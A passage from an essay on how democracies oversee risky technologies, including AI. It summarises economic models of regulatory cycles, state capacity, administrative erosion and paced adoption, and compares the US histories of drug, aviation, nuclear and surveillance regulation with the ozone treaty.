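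The share k is unlikely to stay fixed, because the people who influence it have to win elections. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) models how elections affect financial rules, which governments have often loosened in booms and tightened after crashes. Its explanation does not depend on lobbying or corruption.

The players are bankers, the people who deposit money with them, an incumbent politician and a challenger. Bankers can put money into a safe investment or a risky one. Limited liability protects them from losses larger than the bank's own capital, so they take as much risk as the law allows. The politician sets a cap on the share of assets that can go into the risky investment. For the public, the best cap is the one at which a bad year would use up the banks' capital but go no further:

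best cap = bank capital as a share of assets ÷ share of the risky investment lost in a bad year

Suppose capital is 10 per cent of assets. If a bad year destroys 20 per cent of the risky investment, the best cap on that investment is 50 per cent of assets. If it destroys half, the best cap is 20 per cent. A competent politician knows which of these is true, but an incompetent one can go only by the public's impression of the risk, and voters cannot tell which sort they have.

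Even an incompetent politician who cared only about the public good, and not about winning votes, would follow public opinion about the risk, so regulation would swing abruptly. The cap would stay at 50 per cent while people thought heavy losses unlikely, then drop to 20 per cent once their fear passed a certain point.

Elections make the swings larger. In a boom, a competent politician who knows that losses would be small also favours a cap of 50 per cent, but choosing it would not distinguish her from an incompetent one. So she raises the cap to, say, 60. An incompetent politician will not copy her, because for all she knows a bad year would destroy half the investment. Voters can then take the looser rule as evidence of competence, which improves her chances of re-election. The looser rule harms the public if a recession comes, because banks lose 12 per cent of their assets and have capital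 of only 10. After a crash, a competent politician who knows that the danger is real makes the rules too strict for the same reason.

An informed politician overshoots most when public opinion is extreme and happens to be right. If everyone is euphoric and she knows the danger is serious, she has no need to exaggerate, because the correct strict rule already proves her competence: an uninformed politician would not dare to impose it.

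This result depends on voters having to judge politicians before they see a rule's consequences, with the rule itself as their main clue. It also depends on some politicians being better informed than others, because otherwise none would need to prove that they are well informed. The model explains why regulation swings further than public opinion, but it takes the swings in opinion as given.

Less extreme public moods would dampen the cycle, as would politicians who cared more about the effects of policy and less about keeping office. Almasi and colleagues suggest that low corruption may be a sign of such politicians, and that this could explain why financial booms in the Nordic countries did not bring excessive deregulation or re-regulation. They also say in their introduction that political polarisation makes overshooting worse, but their formulas imply otherwise. In a boom, the overshoot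 is proportional to

1 ÷ (polarisation × politicians' concern for public welfare)

and so gets smaller as polarisation rises. Voters who choose mainly by party give politicians less reason to show competence. At very low polarisation the signal breaks down for a different reason: a reputation for competence is worth so much that incompetent politicians would copy any rule, however extreme.

The premise that some politicians know how much harm the technology would do is doubtful for AI, because specialists themselves disagree. A government without that knowledge could still switch suddenly from lax to strict rules as opinion changed, but it would have no private information to signal. In terms of the backlog, k rises after visible harm and falls when people feel safe in either version. Oversight then moves within a range, consistent with the persistence view, as long as something keeps k from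 falling to zero and staying there.

### When state and society keep each other strong

An organised public that the government cannot ignore might prevent it. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models a long contest between an elite that controls the state and the rest of society. The elite builds state capacity, such as the ability to collect taxes and enforce decisions. Citizens build their capacity to act together through assemblies, associations, strikes and protests. The stronger side usually wins, though luck plays a part, and the winner takes the country's income.

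Both kinds of capacity wear away unless somebody renews them:

change in capacity = new investment − wear

What happens next depends on two assumptions. The first is that effort helps most when the sides are evenly matched, because a little extra strength may then decide the outcome. A side that is far ahead or far behind gains little from trying harder. The second is that building capacity is harder below a certain threshold. A new tax system, for example, needs trained and supervised officials across the country before it raises much money.

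Small early differences can then lead to three different outcomes. In a despotic state, citizens have stopped organising, their capacity has fallen to zero, and the elite needs only moderate strength to stay in control. In a weak state, society is organised and the central state has withered. In what Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state, each side's strength gives the other a reason to invest, and both reach the highest capacity the model allows.

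Each side has to keep building capacity after it gets there. If capacity wears away by five points a year, each has to add five points a year to stay level. A short lapse does little harm, because the sides are still close enough for effort to be worthwhile. But if one side falls far enough behind, catching up no longer seems worth the effort, and the gap grows.

A shock can open such a gap. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is Brandenburg-Prussia, where representative assemblies called Estates had to approve taxes. The ruler, Frederick William, wanted a stronger army after the Thirty Years' War. In 1653 he exempted the nobility from tax in return for 530,000 thalers over six years and, more importantly, the right to collect the money himself. He used his new officials to tax without the Estates' consent, and by 1659 he had restricted the Estates to local matters through intimidation and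 arrests.

The Swiss cantons, by contrast, responded to the Habsburg threat by building a common government that they continued to control. They had their own assemblies and no strong ruler above them. In Montenegro, constant fighting with the Ottomans was not enough to make the clans accept a central state. The effect of a shock therefore depends on the balance of power when it arrives. A security crisis over AI might strengthen accountable institutions in one country and free the executive from their control in another.

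The historical evidence for the model is thin. Acemoglu and Robinson claim that balanced states end up more capable than despotic ones. As evidence, they estimate that in 1860 taxes took about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland and 5 per cent in Prussia. But the recorded Swiss figure, which covers only central government, is about 1.8 per cent. They had no cantonal tax figures from that period, so they inferred the total partly from the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and later.

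People who fall behind probably don't always become discouraged, either. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves cite research finding that army attacks on rural civilians in El Salvador's civil war pushed people towards joining the fight. The outcome also depends on how much both sides care about the distant future. If they care enough, the despotic and weak outcomes disappear and every starting point leads to the balanced one. The danger of a lasting collapse comes from players who give little weight to what happens after them.

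In the inclusive state, the contest never ends, as in the persistence view, but oversight is not weak. In the basic model, two evenly matched sides that both start out weak grow stronger together. An underfunded regulator facing a poorly organised public would be in transition, towards something better or worse. The model also has only two players, whereas AI companies could side with the state against the public, side with the public against the state, or resist both.

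Nobody can measure how close a country is to tipping. Acemoglu and Robinson's book *The Narrow Corridor* presents the same idea as a path that countries follow between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak, but it does not plot any country's course. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had language models score state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade, on scales from 0 to 10. The scores for society tracked V-Dem's expert ratings closely in China and France but not at all in the United States, where V-Dem's rating hardly varies. Decade-to-decade changes in the scores for the state were almost unrelated to V-Dem's measure of control over territory, which is a much narrower concept. Even where the scores match V-Dem's, that is weak evidence of their accuracy, since the models' training data probably included V-Dem's. Songhori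 drew the corridor's edges only as an illustration, so the plots cannot show when a country is about to leave it.

### Procedures that a successor inherits

A ruler may not need to overpower anyone if he can get harmful decisions approved through normal channels. *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, by Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers, models this danger where governments use AI in their own administration. Events take place in three stages:

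1. Legislators and agencies set up safeguards. These determine who can submit decisions for review, how far the reviewers are separate from the officials who carry decisions out, and how quickly courts or others can reverse a bad decision.
2. Under pressure to save money and time, institutions adopt AI-assisted procedures. They choose how many decisions to handle this way and how far to standardise the criteria for approval.
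3. A new executive inherits the whole system. The successor is autocratic with probability δ and democratic with probability 1 − δ.

An autocratic successor can break the law openly and hope to get away with it. Alternatively, he can work in the grey area that every legal system has. His officials draft a doubtful measure, see whether it passes review, change the wording or the order of steps, and try again. Peterson calls this "within-form erosion", because each action has the proper form while the limits on power get weaker. Its chance of success follows the usual rule for repeated attempts:

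chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

An attempt succeeds if the measure passes review, does serious damage and stays in force long enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success and that officials can try twenty versions at each point where the system makes decisions. With five such points, they have 100 attempts and a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success. With fifty points, they have 1,000 attempts and a 63 per cent chance. If δ is 0.1, the risk before anyone knows who will take power is a tenth of those figures. Limiting officials to ten versions at each of fifty points would cut the chance from 63 to 39 per cent. Faster courts also reduce the risk, by making a harmful measure less likely to last.

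The threshold in this model is the scale at which the autocrat's chance of success passes whatever level society is willing to accept. In Peterson's simplest version it is

critical scale = (−ln(1 − p) − m) ÷ (v × s)

where p is the highest acceptable chance, m is the risk that exists without these procedures, s is the degree of standardisation, and v measures how much extra risk a large, standardised system brings under the existing safeguards. Twice as much standardisation halves the scale that a country can safely adopt. In the illustration above, a limit of 10 per cent allows five decision points but not six. Peterson describes the danger as rising sharply with scale, but nothing in the formula breaks at the threshold itself. A country just below it is only slightly safer than one just above.

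A reform that makes decisions easier to audit can increase the total risk. Suppose a first round of reform creates proper records and consistent rules. It cuts the chance of successful open abuse from 50 to 20 per cent but raises the chance of successful within-form erosion from 5 to 10 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds falls from 52.5 to 28 per cent. A second round has less open abuse left to prevent, so it cuts that chance only from 20 to 18 per cent. But it makes the approval criteria so uniform that the chance of within-form erosion doubles to 20 per cent, and the combined risk rises to about 34 per cent.

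Peterson separates the two parts of the reform and finds that auditability, meaning better records for outside overseers, reduces risk or leaves it unchanged, while standard criteria that insiders can learn always increase it. Governments tend to adopt both together because human reviewers are scarce. If staff can examine 1,000 borderline cases a month and the software marks one case in ten as borderline, the agency can handle 10,000 cases a month. To handle 50,000, it has to cut the borderline share to one in fifty and settle many more cases by fixed criteria. An agency that used AI to clear its backlog could therefore raise k and also make itself easier to misuse.

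Later governments may repair only part of the damage. If a budget crisis pushes a country past the threshold, a democratic government that then wants to reduce the risk has to rebuild systems that are already delivering services. It will stop when further changes no longer seem worthwhile, which can happen before the country is back below the threshold.

The conclusion depends on standardisation helping insiders find gaps faster than it closes them. If clearer rules shrink the grey area quickly enough, more standardisation can be safe. The conclusion also depends on diminishing returns, meaning later reforms prevent less open abuse than earlier ones. Both assumptions are plausible, but Peterson does not test them with data. The risk may be greater than in the model where agencies share the same software, since a trick that works in one could work in others. The model also leaves out officials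 who refuse orders or leak documents. Peterson thinks such resistance makes abuse harder in traditional bureaucracies and that automation would weaken this resistance.

### Slowing adoption to learn about harm

In the backlog example, better institutions could not keep up with problems that multiplied every year, so the remaining option is to slow the arrival of new problems. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous.

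At the start, nobody knows whether a disaster will ever come. If it does, sectors already using the technology suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back. Society learns by waiting, because the longer it goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever come. In the model's numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is the kind that causes a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce that chance to about 8 per cent, and 40 years reduce it to about 3 per cent.

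A sector should adopt the technology when

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value of all the resulting losses

Sectors where a disaster would do little damage pass this test first, so the best policy is gradual adoption that typically speeds up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, with an even chance that the sector could not switch back to the old technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

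In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the present, so less is lost by a short delay. The effect is extremely sensitive to the discount rate, which they set at 4 per cent. At that rate, a yearly loss that grows by 2.6 per cent has a present value of about 71 times its first year's amount. If the loss grows by 3.8 per cent, the multiple is 500. The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate that almost equals the discount rate, so it would be a mistake to read it as a timetable for AI.

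Unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this if regulators knew enough to set a different rate for each sector. A uniform tax slows adoption everywhere but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, which is a problem if the greatest public harm comes where companies have least to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Their alternative is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely but makes the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. They compare this to the EU's practice of regulating AI by the risk of each use.

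The case for waiting depends on harm being large and partly irreversible, and on society learning about that harm over time even if nobody uses the technology. If the damage is smaller than the output gained, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. If the danger shows up only in use, society learns very little from a decade in which few people use the technology. Small trials would then be more useful than waiting, although a trial could itself cause irreversible harm.

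In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They find that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a company may scale up a technology in each period. Regulators raise the cap faster or slower as evidence comes in, and they do not need to know everything the company knows. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap has usually learned something worrying or sees value in waiting, and its caution also benefits the public. This reasoning holds only if companies are at least as willing to take risks as the public is, and if regulators can see how far a company has scaled up and stop it at the cap.

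A speed limit also buys time to build institutions and find technical remedies. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, a speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to replace later, whatever happened in the meantime. Their proof assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so a new government that cared more about growth, or less about the people at risk, could still raise the limit.

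## How oversight of earlier powerful technologies developed

How long a democracy takes to respond to a dangerous technology, and whether the response lasts, are partly questions of fact. The United States has overseen medicines, aviation, nuclear energy and electronic surveillance for decades, and it has tightened and loosened its oversight of each several times. By contrast, most of the argument about the international treaty that protects the ozone layer has ended.

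| | Medicines | Aviation | Nuclear energy | Electronic surveillance | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wide use | By the early 1800s | About 1918 | 1957 | 1945 | 1950s |
| First documented serious harm | 1848, adulterated imports | 1908, death of a passenger | 1945, atomic bombings | 1975, Senate inquiry | 1974 predicted, 1985 observed |
| First binding rule | 1906 | 1926 | 1946 | 1978 | 1978 in the US, 1987 by treaty |
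| Years from harm to rule | 58 | 18 | 1 | 3 (but 33 from first use) | 4 from prediction to US rule, 2 from observation to treaty |
| Main strengthening | 1938, 1962 | 1938, 1958, 1974, 2020 | 1974, 1980 | 2015 | 1990, 1992, 2016 |
| Main weakening | Industry fees from 1992 (disputed) | Wider delegation from 2005 | New rules from 2025 (disputed) | 2001 to 2008, 2025 | None lasting |
| Recent position | Core duties intact, agency short of staff and leaders | Delegation tightened in 2020, partly relaxed in 2025 | Regulator rewriting its rules in 2026 | Privacy board without a quorum after removals in 2025 | Chemicals almost gone, ozone recovering |

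Several of these dates depend on definitions. For medicines, the first binding rule here means the first general law on drugs sold within the country. The lag is 58 years, or 26 if counted from the first attempt to pass such a law. For surveillance, the harm began long before anyone outside the government could document it.

### Medicines

American customs officers began inspecting imported drugs in 1848. According to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist called for a national food and drug law in 1880. Congress rejected it, and legislators introduced more than 100 further bills over the next 25 years. The law passed in 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but companies did not have to submit anything to the government before selling a product.

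Officials had to prove in court that a label was false, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered false claims about ingredients but not about cures. Congress extended it to cures the next year, but only where the seller intended to defraud. Intent was hard to prove. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found in his favour.

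A bill to replace the 1906 law reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous chemical relative of antifreeze, and 107 people died, many of them children. The company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing alcohol, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains. In 1938 Congress passed the new law, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, although approval was automatic if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act in time.

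The next major law followed the thalidomide disaster, which happened mostly outside the United States. The sleeping pill caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe, and in 1962 newspapers reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. Congress responded by requiring proof that drugs work and ending automatic approval. The scandal was about safety rather than effectiveness, but it won enough votes to pass reforms that Senator Estes Kefauver, who had spent years holding hearings on drug prices and poor evidence, had prepared for other reasons. The FDA then had outside experts review 4,000 drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone.

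Courts and Congress have also restrained the FDA. In 1976 Congress barred it from limiting the strength of vitamins, and in 1977 from banning saccharin. But Congress soon restored some powers that the courts had taken away. In 1952 the Supreme Court found the FDA's power to inspect factories too vague to enforce as criminal law, and Congress clarified it in 1953. After a court struck down a 1998 rule requiring companies to test certain drugs in children, a 2003 statute gave the FDA the power to require such tests.

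By the 1980s the main complaint about the FDA's drug reviews was delay. Reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017 (*FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*). Much of the extra review capacity came from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees if it committed to review deadlines. The fees covered 7 per cent of the cost of the drug review programme in 1993 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*, 2024) and 77 per cent in the year to September 2025 (FDA, *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*).

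Companies get influence from the process of renewing these fees. The fees themselves do not buy approvals, because companies owe them when they apply and the FDA pools the money. The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate the FDA's commitments in private, and Congress has generally accepted the terms unchanged. If a renewal failed, the FDA would lose about three quarters of its money for drug review. The FDA also holds parallel meetings with the public. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 of the 54 attendees examined from the latest completed round had ties to the drug industry, and describes the meetings as mainly listening sessions.

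It is less clear whether the fees weakened the FDA's standards. The share of new approvals supported by at least two pivotal trials, the large studies meant to settle whether a drug works, fell from 80.6 per cent in 1995–1997 to 52.8 per cent in 2015–2017. New programmes for serious diseases could explain part of the fall. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared drugs approved within two months of a fee-law deadline with the rest. Severe safety problems later appeared in 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved near a deadline and 3 per cent of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA disputed the analysis, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* Carpenter said nobody could tell whether the deadlines caused the problems. Drugs with doubtful evidence may take longer to review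 and so reach the deadline more often.

The requirements of 1938 and 1962 remain in force, but the FDA is poorly placed to apply them. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff in 2025. The commissioner resigned in May 2026, and the acting replacement's resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of the presidential term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026). Meanwhile, the next fee agreement, published in draft in August, is due in Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

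### Aviation

In 1908 Army lieutenant Thomas Selfridge died when an aircraft flown by Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration. After the First World War, pilots with little training flew surplus military aircraft, and their crashes scared off passengers and investors, so the industry asked for federal rules. The Air Commerce Act of 1926, passed 18 years after Selfridge's death, had the Department of Commerce license pilots and certify aircraft.

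The department also promoted aviation, ran the navigation aids and investigated crashes, including those its own equipment might have caused. It blamed the airline for a 1935 crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting, but a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress created a separate safety board in 1938, but President Roosevelt merged it into another agency two years later. Crash investigators gained lasting independence through a 1974 law that took the National Transportation Safety Board, founded in 1967, out of the Department of Transportation.

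The National Transportation Safety Board publishes what it thinks caused an accident and makes recommendations, which the Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days. Regulators can refuse, but they must do so publicly. The board cannot fine anyone or change a rule, so its investigators have no past regulatory decisions of their own to defend.

Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. A 2005 rule gave companies more control by allowing them to run whole certification units and choose their members. By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people was overseeing a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

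Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software to push the nose down in some conditions. The software relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly if that sensor failed. Boeing kept the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts.

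The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). It also criticised Boeing's influence over the FAA and what it called conflicted representation, in which Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA still worked for Boeing.

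The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a company's unit, and manufacturers must disclose systems like the one on the MAX. The FAA tightened control again after a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, when it capped Boeing's production. It loosened control in autumn 2025, when it raised the cap and again let Boeing sign off on some finished aircraft.

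American passenger aviation had an excellent overall safety record even while one manufacturer was weakly supervised. Airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, when 67 people died in a collision near Washington. This record probably made heavy delegation of oversight look harmless.

### Nuclear energy

The United States regulated nuclear energy before it had a nuclear industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, made the technology a government monopoly under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law opened it to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging and regulating nuclear power. The first full-scale civilian power station opened in 1957.

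Congress supervised the Atomic Energy Commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could write legislation as well as hold hearings. Its members knew the subject well and mostly wanted more reactors. Because the subject was secret and technical, other legislators left it to them. The arrangement produced plenty of expert oversight with little dispute, but it also confined bad news to a small group. In 1965 a study for the commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 45,000 people, and the commission did not publish the figures until 1973.

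By 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission's own scientists had testified that they doubted reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. That year Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), leaving the promotion of nuclear power to a different agency. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lost its powers in 1977, and several committees then shared oversight of nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC stationed more inspectors permanently at reactors and required emergency plans.

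In later decades, critics usually faulted the NRC for being too strict and too slow. The reactors it authorised in Georgia in 2012 were the first it had approved for construction since 1978, though high costs and slow growth in demand explain much of the gap. Like the FDA, the NRC has drawn most of its budget from industry fees, in its case since 1990, without becoming known for leniency. How strict a regulator is may depend less on whether industry funds it than on who negotiates the terms of the funding.

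In 2024, Congress passed a bipartisan law to speed up nuclear licensing. President Trump went further in May 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14300, directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The new rules must set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and weigh safety concerns against the economic and national security benefits of nuclear energy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In June 2025, Trump also removed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

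Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) listed 21 rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to propose by July 2026, ahead of a 23 November deadline. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) describes how the NRC has attached conditional expiry dates to some regulations. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened requirements for the hearings it must hold on some licences even if nobody objects. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC expects reviews under its new licensing framework to take 18 months or less and perhaps cost applicants half as much.

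Congress separated regulation from promotion in 1974, and the order brings some of the promoter's aims back into the regulator's work. Commissioners who can lose their jobs for disagreeing with the president will also find it harder to refuse a licence he wants granted. The effect on safety is harder to judge. Reactors will not necessarily be less safe, because a regulator can waste years on questions that have little to do with accidents. Supporters of nuclear power blame such delays for keeping coal and gas plants open.

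### Electronic surveillance

With surveillance, the government itself needs overseeing, and it can classify the evidence. From 1945, three telegraph companies gave American intelligence agencies copies of international telegrams without warrants. By the 1970s, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to keep. Almost nobody outside the programme knew about it, so few people could complain.

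Activists stole files from an FBI office in 1971, and in December 1974 the *New York Times* exposed domestic spying by the CIA. A Senate committee under Frank Church then spent more than a year investigating the agencies. It documented the telegram programme and the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King, which included an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and in 1978 passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The act required agencies to persuade a judge that the target was a foreign power or its agent before wiretapping inside the country.

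The court that hears these requests meets in secret, and for decades it heard only from the government. Critics called it a rubber stamp because it approved more than 33,000 applications and rejected 11 between 1979 and 2012. But the court had more influence than its rejection rate suggests. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, reported that about a quarter of applications in one period of 2013 changed substantially during the court's review.

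After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised wiretaps without going to the court. Newspapers disclosed this in 2005, and Congress responded in 2008 by legalising much of the programme. Under what is now section 702 of the Act, the court approves general procedures once a year, and agencies choose individual foreign targets themselves. They also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those targets.

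In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a secret order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court under which a telephone company handed over records of all its customers' calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, concluded that the collection had no proper legal basis and found no case in which the records had changed the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection, let outside lawyers argue before the court in important cases and required the government to publish or summarise the court's major opinions.

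The board itself has been fragile. Congress created it in 2004, on the recommendation of the commission on the September 2001 attacks, and placed it inside the White House. A 2007 law made it independent, but it then had no members until 2012. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) describes how two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May. The judge, again Reggie Walton, wrote that unlimited power to remove members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

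The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling in July. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The timing mattered because section 702 was due for renewal in 2026. LeBlanc also told Just Security that the European Union had relied heavily on the board when agreeing to let personal data flow to the United States. No law had abolished the board or narrowed its duties.

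### A case that looks settled

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans after the Second World War. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed the predicted damage. Manufacturers called the theory unproven, and progress on regulation stopped for several years. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

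Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a near-total ban from 1996. Every country has since joined. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply, so governments knew whom to regulate. Substitutes were feasible but more expensive, so no company could sell many of them while rivals still offered cheap CFCs. A ban that applied to everyone removed that problem. DuPont, which had opposed controls, supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Poorer countries might have refused the extra cost, so the treaty gave them more time and a fund to help pay for the change.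 It also barred members from trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

Emissions of banned gases could also be measured without the cooperation of producers or their governments. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one such gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although every country had reported production at or near zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China by analysing air samples from Korea and Japan. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Governments had missed the violations for several years before the measurements revealed them.

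Even this treaty needed an amendment in 2016 to phase down some of the CFC substitutes, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. But hardly any government argues for bringing back CFCs, so the treaty has settled that issue by a reasonable standard.

AI meets these conditions only in part. Few companies can train the most capable models, which makes oversight easier, but many more can use or modify models that others have released. Most uses of AI have no safer substitute that does the same job at a slightly higher price. No physical measurement like air sampling can detect discrimination or a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

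### Slow warnings and fast laws

In all four American cases, legislators ignored years of warnings and then acted fairly quickly after a shock.

| Shock | Response | Months between |
|---|---|---|
| News of thalidomide, July 1962 | Drug effectiveness law, October 1962 | 3 |
| Elixir deaths, October 1937 | Drug safety law, June 1938 | 8 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | NRC emergency planning rules, August 1980 | 17 |
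| Snowden disclosures, June 2013 | End of bulk phone records collection, June 2015 | 24 |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | Law creating the FAA, August 1958 | 26 |
| First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | Aircraft certification reform, December 2020 | 26 |
| Death of Senator Cutting, May 1935 | Separate air safety board, June 1938 | 37 |
| Press reports on domestic spying, December 1974 | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, October 1978 | 46 |

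In the two fastest cases, supporters of reform already had a bill before Congress. Deaths alone had not been enough to get a law passed. Before 1912, an unlabelled teething syrup containing morphine killed many infants, and the only federal response was a weak ban on fraudulent claims. Elixir Sulfanilamide, a single product from a single company, killed its victims within weeks, so the cause was clear. AI harms that build up slowly, such as biased hiring, are more like the harm from the syrup.

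Oversight of medicines and surveillance lagged for different reasons. Officials knew for decades that medicines were causing harm but could not get a law through Congress. Secrecy caused most of the delay in overseeing surveillance, and Congress legislated within about three years of the Senate inquiry. A faster legislature would have done little about the collection of telegrams while it was secret.

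Once these regimes existed, opponents seldom repealed their central requirements. Oversight weakened instead through delegation, vacancies, exceptions and new procedures, which attract less attention than repeal. It usually began to recover when someone the regulated organisation did not control provided information. Kelsey, Snowden and the congressional investigators all did this, though from very different positions.

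Oversight developed differently across these technologies. Until the 1960s, the history of drug law fits a regulatory ratchet, in which each crisis adds rules that governments seldom remove. Surveillance law looks more like a regulatory cycle, in which controls tighten after abuses and loosen after an attack. The incentives also differed. An airline loses customers if people think flying is dangerous, so it has reason to accept rules that make every airline safer. An intelligence agency rarely suffers when the public does not know what it is doing. AI companies are somewhere between the two, because customers will notice a chatbot that gives bad answers but may never learn about a dangerous capability.

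Drug companies must prove safety and effectiveness, and aircraft must be certified. Both rules have lasted long enough to count as settled, though disputes about fees, deadlines and delegation have continued for decades. These cases therefore support a mixture of the settlement and persistence views, in which the basic duty becomes accepted but its enforcement stays incomplete and disputed. Surveillance fits the persistence view better, since Congress keeps revisiting how far the controls should reach.

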